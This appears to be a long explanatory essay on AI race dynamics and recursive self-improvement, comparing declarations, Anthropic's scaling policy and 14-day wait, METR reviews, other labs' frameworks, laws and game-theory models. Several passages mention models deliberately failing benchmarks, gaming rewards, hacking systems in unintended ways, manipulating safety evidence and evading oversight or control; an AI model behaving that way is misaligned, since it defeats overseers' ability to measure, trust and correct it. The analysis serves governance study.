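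The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely, and "strong public buy-in". By June 2026, 134,015 people had signed it, according to the institute. The statement mentions neither racing nor self-improvement, but a ban that held would remove the goal of a race to superintelligence. The ban would be harder to apply to recursive self-improvement, because nobody knows how capable a system would become before its progress levelled off. A company could start the process with a system short of superintelligence and find out too late that it had passed that threshold.

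*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers both concerns. It repeats the demand for a ban under the heading "No Superintelligence Race", and another clause bars developers from designing AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve". Faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026). Signatories range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden. Mustafa Suleyman also signed, although he leads AI at Microsoft, which set up a superintelligence team in 2025.

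Pope Leo XIV approached AI through Catholic teaching on human dignity in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier pope's letter on industrial workers' conditions. The Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the encyclical's subject as "safeguarding the human person", which is much broader than racing or self-improvement.

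The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which came out of a meeting at the Vatican that July, compares an "equally dangerous AI race" to the nuclear arms race and asks for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. It also says that nobody should start, and no government should allow, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. Its signatories include Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

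These texts use similar language about self-improvement but draw the line in different places.

| Text | What the clause covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principle 22 (2017) | AI designed to improve or copy itself, with rapid results | Strict safety and control measures |
| Scientists' statement, Beijing (2024) | AI that copies or improves itself, including by building new AI | Explicit human approval and assistance |
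| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) | AI that can improve itself autonomously | A ban on designing it |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly (2026) | Fully automated self-improvement | The means to monitor and halt it |

None of the four clauses clearly restricts what Anthropic does now, because people still direct and supervise the research that Claude leads. Anthropic's 14-day wait is brief and voluntary, but it applies to this research, so in that respect it goes further than any of them.

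A rule that applies only to full automation could take effect too late, since research can accelerate before then. A company could also avoid the rule by having one person approve decisions without much time to examine them. The 2024 wording is slightly better on this point because it requires assistance as well as approval, though the scientists didn't define how much assistance is enough.

### Are the principles too vague to bind anyone?

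Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Conn in 2017 that Principle 18 lacked "any operational form". A race needs at least two participants, and each can say that it is only making its own weapons more accurate and that the other should relax. The principle doesn't help anyone decide who is at fault.

Richard Stevens, a lawyer, complains more broadly in Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* that vague terms give power to the experts who interpret them. For instance, Principle 10 asks developers to align AI with "human values" but doesn't say which values or who should choose them. Stevens doesn't discuss Principle 22, but his point applies there too, because the people best placed to say what counts as a strict safety measure work for the companies that would have to follow it.

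California's 2023 resolution gives some support to this criticism. It required nothing from companies, so they had little reason to oppose it, and the committee's analysis listed no registered supporters or opponents. A year later, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put legal duties on frontier developers, and the governor vetoed it.

Experimental evidence also suggests that codes of ethics have little effect by themselves. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical problems from their field. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of a leading computing association, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of the others. The experiment tested a single reading of one code, so it can't rule out slower effects on what a profession considers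 acceptable.

Several people who discussed the Asilomar Principles in 2017 hoped for a slower effect of this kind. Bart Selman of Cornell University said the main value of Principle 18 was to start a discussion within and between countries. The philosopher Patrick Lin said in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) that researchers would have to develop a shared culture before they could cooperate to avoid a race. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought race avoidance would be hard to police unless people accepted the principle.

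Culture may not be enough, however. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that cutting corners on safety is "really just an act of selfishness". Moral pressure might work if selfishness were the only problem, but companies may also race because they sincerely think a rival's victory would be dangerous, which is the "enmity" in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A principle against selfishness won't persuade these companies, because they think they are protecting everyone else.

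Vague wording has advantages too. Principle 22 is still relevant nine years later mainly because its terms are general. The specific word "designed" fits less well now, because few people in 2017 expected a general language model to do AI research. General wording also let competitors sign the same text, though this helps little if they interpret it differently.

Scientists' principles can gain force when a funder adopts them, as happened after an earlier meeting at Asilomar. In 1975, biologists met there to discuss experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, some of which they had already paused voluntarily. They matched types of experiment to levels of physical and biological containment, so laboratories could tell which precautions to take. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded, and scientists who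 ignored them could lose their grants.

The AI principles of 2017 had neither the detailed levels nor a funder with that kind of power. The OpenAI Charter shows that detail wouldn't have been enough without enforcement. Its promise to stop competing was far more specific than Principle 5, but OpenAI could leave it out of its new principles without anyone's permission. The criticism is therefore right that these texts have little force, but it is less convincing as an argument against writing them.

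### Do future dangers displace present harms?

Some researchers object that the later calls draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. After the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, published a reply. They said the letter spread fear and hype about imaginary "digital minds". They wanted rules on the exploitation of workers, the use of other people's data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also argued that exaggerating what AI can do helps the companies that sell it.

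They didn't defend the race, though. They described it as a set of decisions companies make for profit, and wanted regulation to change those decisions, so both sides could support rules against rushing products to market. Their main disagreement was over superintelligence.

Fairness appeared in at least three-quarters of the documents in each review of guidelines, while no review found self-improvement often enough to count it separately. The reviews therefore give little support to the claim that concern about future dangers has displaced concern about present harms. If either subject drew attention away from the other, fairness drew it away from self-improvement, at least until about 2022.

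Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People who read about AI threatening human survival became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did.

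Ministers' time and space on summit agendas are scarcer than public concern. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, complained in an open letter that the summit's narrow focus on frontier AI had shut out the people and workers AI affected most. The letter is better evidence of displacement than anything in the guidelines, though it concerns only one meeting.

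Campaigners have since tried to combine the two agendas. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter to the US government about both present harms and emerging threats. Only two of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* deal directly with superintelligence or self-improvement. Many of the others cover existing problems, such as chatbots that manipulate children. Even so, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US union federation, added a separate statement asking for work to be central to the debate.

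The objection has also become somewhat weaker since 2023, because AI research has already sped up, as METR's inspection of Anthropic showed.

The Pro-Human Declaration opposes both AI monopolies and a race to superintelligence, and the remedies for these two problems can conflict. Breaking up a dominant company could lower prices and spread power, but in most models of the race, more competitors make a disaster more likely. A safety rule that bound every company would reduce this conflict, because governments could then encourage competition without leaving each company to decide how much it could spend on safety.

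## Company thresholds and government commitments

To turn a principle such as "strict safety measures" into a rule that staff can follow, somebody must decide what to measure, what level matters, what must happen at that level, and who checks. A road speed limit covers all four. The measure is speed, the level might be 50 kilometres per hour, drivers must stay below it, and the police check. Rules on self-improving AI usually lack at least one of these details, and often the company does its own checking.

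### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI that advances AI research in October 2024 and has revised it several times since. The version that took effect on July 8, 2026 is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company counts the threshold as met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
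- AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. Twice that rate means two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

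The July revision covers the case where AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but good ideas become so much harder to find that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect an acceleration. That is sensible for a rule meant to catch the start of dramatic RSI. But Anthropic could then depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the threshold, as long as the pace held steady and AI couldn't yet replace everyone. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

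### Whether Anthropic crossed it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the effect of AI on the company's research at less than a factor of two, though a private version said the true figure might be higher. Brinsa adds that the private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR read the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR would have preferred the public report to say "roughly two".

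In early November, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it, after reading METR's inspection and its main estimate of 1.9. By the time Anthropic announced the 14-day wait at the end of the month, it had also said that it had met the threshold.

Cotra's reading fits the policy's wording better than the prospectus does. The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, so a company that thinks it may imminently reach that level is arguably close to having met it. The difference between 1.9 and 2 is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. The delay matters more than that difference, because three and a half months passed between the August report and the end of November, which is seven months' worth of progress at double the old pace.

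### What the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company's own plan for that level is to:

- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- fund unconventional research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers in the world
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings
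- become better at finding ways around its own filters than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal on filters on October 6, almost three months early. It built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared the results with what outsiders had found between April and September. The goal is a good example of a target that a company can pass or fail. However, the filters protect against misuse by customers, not against a model that misbehaves while doing research inside the company.

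Anthropic recommends much more for the industry. It thinks that, at this threshold, every frontier developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal its models and use them for catastrophic harm, that nobody on its staff, including the chief executive, could misuse them that way, and that the models have no dangerous goals. It also warns that AI may by then have done much of the safety analysis and could have manipulated the evidence. But the company doesn't promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

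### Who checks Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide whether development should continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in governing the company. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

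An outside review is required only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic judged in August that it was just below two, so it didn't have to get a review, but it gave METR access anyway.

The trust can also demand a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

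The terms of METR's reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the inspection it published in November, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The policy sets stricter terms for compulsory reviews. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and they may publish anything except confidential information.

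There is some evidence that METR uses its freedom to criticise. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but wrote that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Reviewers can only criticise, however, because nothing in the policy lets them hold back a model.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors, but it is an odd choice of reviewer when the question is whether people can trust Claude.

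### The promise to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if protections weren't ready. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, is much less demanding because it drops that promise (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor quotes a board member who preferred a flexible response over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Competition was central to Anthropic's stated reasons. Its current policy describes a collective action problem in which the risk to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

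This agrees with models of the race in which one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to, because keeping the promise might later put the company at a disadvantage.

What remains depends on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
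|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
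| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise to delay while in the lead will rarely apply if the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says they are. The promise to match careful competitors no longer applies if a single competitor with such a model is careless. Neither promise covers the most dangerous kind of race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then.

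There is a case for conditional promises. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors roughly resembles the agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm slows down if the others do. But competitors need a way to verify one another's precautions, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version), compared below, have similar clauses.

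| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How long a generation of improvement takes, or how good an AI research agent is | The pace of AI progress, or whether AI can replace a research team |
| Level | Five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months, or a superhuman research agent | "Substantially" faster than historical rates, or full automation of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
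| Required action | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale use inside the company |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

Of the three companies' rules, only OpenAI's requires a halt at its threshold, but it also applies much later. OpenAI gives the example of an advance as big as the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in about four weeks. A company working at twice its old speed would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Because the faster speed has to last for several months, OpenAI could make 15 months' worth of progress in three months before the measurement was complete. The clause about a superhuman research agent could apply sooner, but OpenAI would have to decide what counts as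 superhuman.

OpenAI also has a lower threshold, which a model reaches when it helps researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Reaching it requires tighter security but not a halt. Google DeepMind does not quantify the word "substantially" in its threshold, so it has more room to decide that it has not crossed it. But its rule explicitly covers use inside the company, where self-improvement would happen.

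OpenAI and Google DeepMind can both relax their safeguards because of competition. OpenAI may do so if it confirms that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind says only that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

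OpenAI's conditions are better than an open-ended exception, but they tie its standard to that of its least careful rival. If OpenAI's protections were rated 8 out of 10 and a rival's 2, OpenAI could lower its own to 3 and still be the more protective company. The requirement not to add much risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement.

The reasoning behind these competition clauses is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already steal or download an equally dangerous model elsewhere, securing another achieves little. But a company's precautions against its own model escaping are useful whatever its rivals do, because each uncontrolled model is a separate danger. None of the three companies limits its clause to misuse.

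### Speed limits and waiting periods

The proposals of late 2026 go further than these frameworks because they would restrict the speed of development. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed only to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei wanted government support for the second step because companies that agree on how fast to work may run into legal problems.

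He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to solve alignment was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the problems clearly enough to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing would have this benefit only if companies used the time for safety work.

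In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which contain most of what a working rule needs. Risk assessments and testing provide the measurements, embedded evaluators do the checking, and the speed limit on self-improvement and the powers to control the pace of frontier AI development set out the required action.

The most specific proposal is a speed limit. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum from routine coding help to "full RSI", which he considers too dangerous for any company. To draw a line between the two, he suggests that a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

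A waiting period is easier to check than a limit on the rate of progress, because anyone with access to the company's records can count days. But someone still has to decide which models are significantly more capable and which work counts as improving future ones. For example, it isn't clear whether the work counts if Claude repairs a fault in training software used for both safety experiments and new products.

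Anthropic's own 14-day version leaves those decisions to Anthropic and is separate from the company's main policy. On December 2 Anthropic still listed the July version of that policy as current, so it could end the experiment without the board approval and published record that a policy change requires.

### How much time would this buy?

Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic who thinks its plan will probably end in human extinction, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond the company's control, so the six waits would add up to 84 days.

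Häggström points out that even this is generous to Anthropic, because he assumes that no progress happens during the wait, but the company can keep using the previous model. Suppose that model makes research twice as fast as it was without AI, and the new one would make it 2.2 times as fast. Over 14 days Anthropic loses 2.8 days' worth of research at the pre-AI pace, which the new model can make up in about 30 hours. Six such waits would delay the outcome by about a week. If the new model made research three times as fast instead, each wait would cause a delay of nearly five days, so the rule becomes more useful as the jumps between models get bigger. A 90-day wait would cause a delay of about eight days with the 2.2-times model and 30 days with the three-times model.

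Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model has a similar problem, because smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Häggström objects on moral grounds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He therefore thinks Anthropic should adopt at least the longer wait without conditions. Amodei would reply that he doesn't think the company is on that course. He believes developers can build AI safely, says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, and considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

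The prospectus makes unilateral restraint look even less likely. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that pacing beyond the embedded evaluators has to apply across the industry. It also presented "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement (RSI), as the core of its business plan and warned that it would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve this. A company can sincerely want a law against full RSI while planning to get as close to it as the law allows. But investors who bought shares because of that plan will have a reason to resist a long wait.

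The measures have some value despite the small estimates, although a 14-day wait does almost nothing to slow frontier AI development. The wait gives staff a fixed period to test a new model before it starts shaping its successor, and finding a problem in that time could prevent much more harm than the delay itself. Anthropic can also show legislators that the rule is workable.

### Limits on capability

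On the day Amodei published his November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

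OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as the measure. It is attractive because a company can calculate it from a single number, without grading the model's work, and before training the model for any particular job.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 by publishing his company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

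The last objection is the most serious, because companies would work around the rule. A developer that reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning. The model would keep getting better at hacking or AI research while its perplexity stayed the same. Reinforcement learning can also teach models to cheat on whatever the developer rewards, so the limit might make them less trustworthy.

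A company facing a limit would game the test in an unusual direction, because it wants its model to look weak. It could, for example, leave the kind of text that the test uses out of the training data. A model could also fail benchmarks on purpose, or because its developer trained it to. Manipulating several measures would be harder than manipulating one, and fooling evaluators who could see how a company had trained its model would be harder than gaming any test. Amodei's plan supplies the inspectors that OpenAI's limits would need, so the two proposals are more compatible than the argument over perplexity suggests.

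### The White House accord

By the time of these proposals, the US government had already accepted weaker commitments. In the accord of September 29, six companies agreed to four layers of control, from internal monitoring up to a board committee. Mascellino reports that companies should also make sure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which several of the signatories' models had recently done. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards.

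The accord's strongest provisions are for checking companies, but it is weak on the standards a checker would need. It names subjects to monitor, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and alignment, but sets no level of danger at which a company must stop and doesn't mention the speed of AI research. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls worked as the company intended even if those controls were feeble. In Gan's model, described earlier, this kind of accord doesn't change the incentive to race.

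The accord has no legal force either, so a company that ignored it would face only embarrassment. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws. Basu reports different but possibly compatible views of what the accord achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

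### Binding law in Europe and California

Lawmakers have made parts of the company frameworks compulsory. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risk, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how these developers can comply. It names loss of control as one of four risks that they must all assess, and its definition of that risk includes AI "autonomously creating or improving AI models". It also lists automated AI research among the capabilities to consider.

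A company can reject the code, as Meta did, but it must then show that it complies with the law in another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company still chooses the level of risk at which it must act, subject to the Commission's scrutiny.

SB 53 took effect in California in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send the state regular summaries. If a loss of control kills or injures someone, they must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.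 The law does not mention automated AI research by name, but its rules on internal use cover some of the dangers of such research.

Under SB 53, California can penalize a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives the company's promises legal weight. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic states in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking the policy would not automatically break the law.

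The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow at $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 67 minutes. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry its executives more than the fine.

Neither law limits the speed of self-improvement or requires a waiting period. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, a much stronger power than any in the White House accord. But the AI Act was written mainly for models on sale, and its recitals exempt some purely internal uses. A developer that kept its best model in the laboratory to build the next one might therefore have no model on the market for the Commission to ask it to withdraw.

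## Whether a race justifies building faster

People who agree that there is an AI race can draw opposite conclusions from it. Some want to restrain the race because it makes a disaster more likely. Others want to win it because they think somebody will, and that a rival's victory would be worse. Amodei expressed both ideas in the September essay, writing that companies must slow down, but also that not building AI might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

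The two positions are compatible, because one is about what everyone should do together and the other about what a company should do alone. Whether a company is right to keep going alone depends on what would happen if it stopped.

### If a careful developer stops

The case for building is that powerful AI is coming whatever any one developer does, and that a careful developer would make the world more dangerous by stopping. It would lose its customers, engineers and chips to a less careful developer, which would lead instead. It would also lose the chance to study the most capable models, show that safeguards work and influence the rules. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic used a version of this argument when the company dropped its promise to pause. Fortune reported that he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead.

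The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. Someone offers George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would do the research with more enthusiasm. Williams used the case to question whether results are all that matters. But even if they are, George's position differs from a new AI company's, because he would fill an existing job and work slowly, while the company adds a competitor and has to work fast.

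For the argument to justify joining the race, three things must be true:

- Somebody else really would take the careful developer's place.
- The careful developer is a good deal safer than that replacement.
- Its presence doesn't speed up everyone else by much.

Suppose a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it led the race, and a careful company would have a 10% chance. If the careful company stays out, the careless one leads. If it joins, each is equally likely to lead, so the average risk falls to 15%. But the extra competition makes both companies hurry, and if that adds more than five percentage points to each one's risk, joining does harm. If the careful company is only slightly safer, with an 18% chance of causing a disaster, the margin shrinks to one point.

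There is some evidence for the first assumption, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 while Anthropic was holding Claude back. But replacement may be only partial. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint lowers the risk from 75% to 57%, even though its rivals keep racing.

Nobody has measured how much safer one leading developer is than another, and each company has an interest in claiming to be the safer one. The industry's history is a reason to be wary of such claims. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, with more emphasis on safety. In 2023, Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to its rivals. All of these founders may have been sincere, but they added three companies to the race.

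In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026), who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, argues that anyone who builds dangerous technology because they could do it more safely than someone else takes on a greater duty "to do everything in your power to change the circumstances". He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason is moral. The duty is a useful test, because developers who believe they are safer than whoever would replace them should regard the race as a misfortune and work hard to end it.

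### Is racing even in the winner's interest?

The argument that a race justifies building faster is more common for races between countries than for races between companies. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply to it on its own terms by asking what would serve a country's self-interest. They score each outcome for a country deciding whether to race, then revise the scores as their argument proceeds.

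| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only you race | Both race | Only your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

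Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a two-sided race because they think its supporters count only some of the dangers. Even successful alignment research, which supporters often hope will make AI safe, would not by itself prevent people from misusing AI, a rival from starting a war to avoid defeat, or society from gradually handing power to machines. Preventing those requires laws and agreements, which take time. Racing also gives alignment researchers less time. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if a country can't risk stopping when a model fails one.

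They lower the score for racing alone because coming first may not bring lasting dominance. A country might need a lead of fifteen AI generations rather than one. Spies could steal the leading model, and experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means resisting a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb a data centre. Self-improving AI might produce a big enough lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control.

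In the bottom row, a country does better by racing only if its rival races too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. The exact fraction means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the scores to matter.

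The third row supports their case less than they suggest. They say racing is no longer the dominant choice there, but it still never scores lower than holding back, and it scores higher if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on the last row and on cooperation being available.

Supporters of racing can reply that if a rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger exists regardless, and holding back only lets the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that anyone can be certain a rival will race no matter what, and argue that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain. They also want treaties with inspections and penalties such as severe sanctions. They are unsure about deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, since that could lead to war.

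This is a good answer for the United States and China, because China is not visibly racing to superintelligence. It works less well for American companies, which are already racing rivals, but their government could impose rules on all of them without a treaty.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland's plan allows for that risk, but someone would have to decide when the talks had failed, and the United States could lose its lead before then.

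### When it pays to start self-improvement

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) studies the narrower choice of whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI) when another party faces the same decision. He shows that whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous RSI is and on whether a second launch adds to the danger.

A player who starts RSI gains a benefit of 1 and gains nothing from the other player's RSI. Starting RSI also causes expected damage r, which hurts both players equally.

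| What happens | Your payoff if the damage adds up | Your payoff if a second launch adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Only you start | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Only the other player starts | −r | −r |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

If the damage adds up, starting changes your payoff by 1 − r whatever the other player does. So you should start if r is below 1 and hold back if it is above. Conitzer gives an example of each possible result:

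- **r = 1/4:** Both players start and each gets 1/2. They are glad they did.
- **r = 3/4:** Both start and each gets −1/2, although they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever r is between 1/2 and 1.
- **r = 3/2:** Neither starts, because the damage to yourself alone outweighs the benefit.

The results change if one launch is as dangerous as two. That would be true if RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. With r at 3/2, a player who starts gets −1/2, whatever the other does. A player who holds back gets 0 if the other also holds back and −3/2 if the other starts. Each player therefore does best by copying what they expect the other to do. Two outcomes are stable, one where both start and one where neither does, and both players prefer the second.

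Conitzer compares the race to neighbours in a two-flat house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but a single candle could burn down the house, and neither would light one if they lived there alone. If one lights candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. He suggests that people could end up in this absurd position through habit. They have always lit tiny candles without trouble, and they carry on when the shops sell only huge ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead, and may assume that everyone will do the same with recursive self-improvement.

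"They'll do it anyway" is therefore a good reason to start only if your own launch adds little danger. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between his two cases. By the same arithmetic, if r is 3/2, you should hold back against a rival that has already started only if a second launch would add more than two-thirds as much damage as the first.

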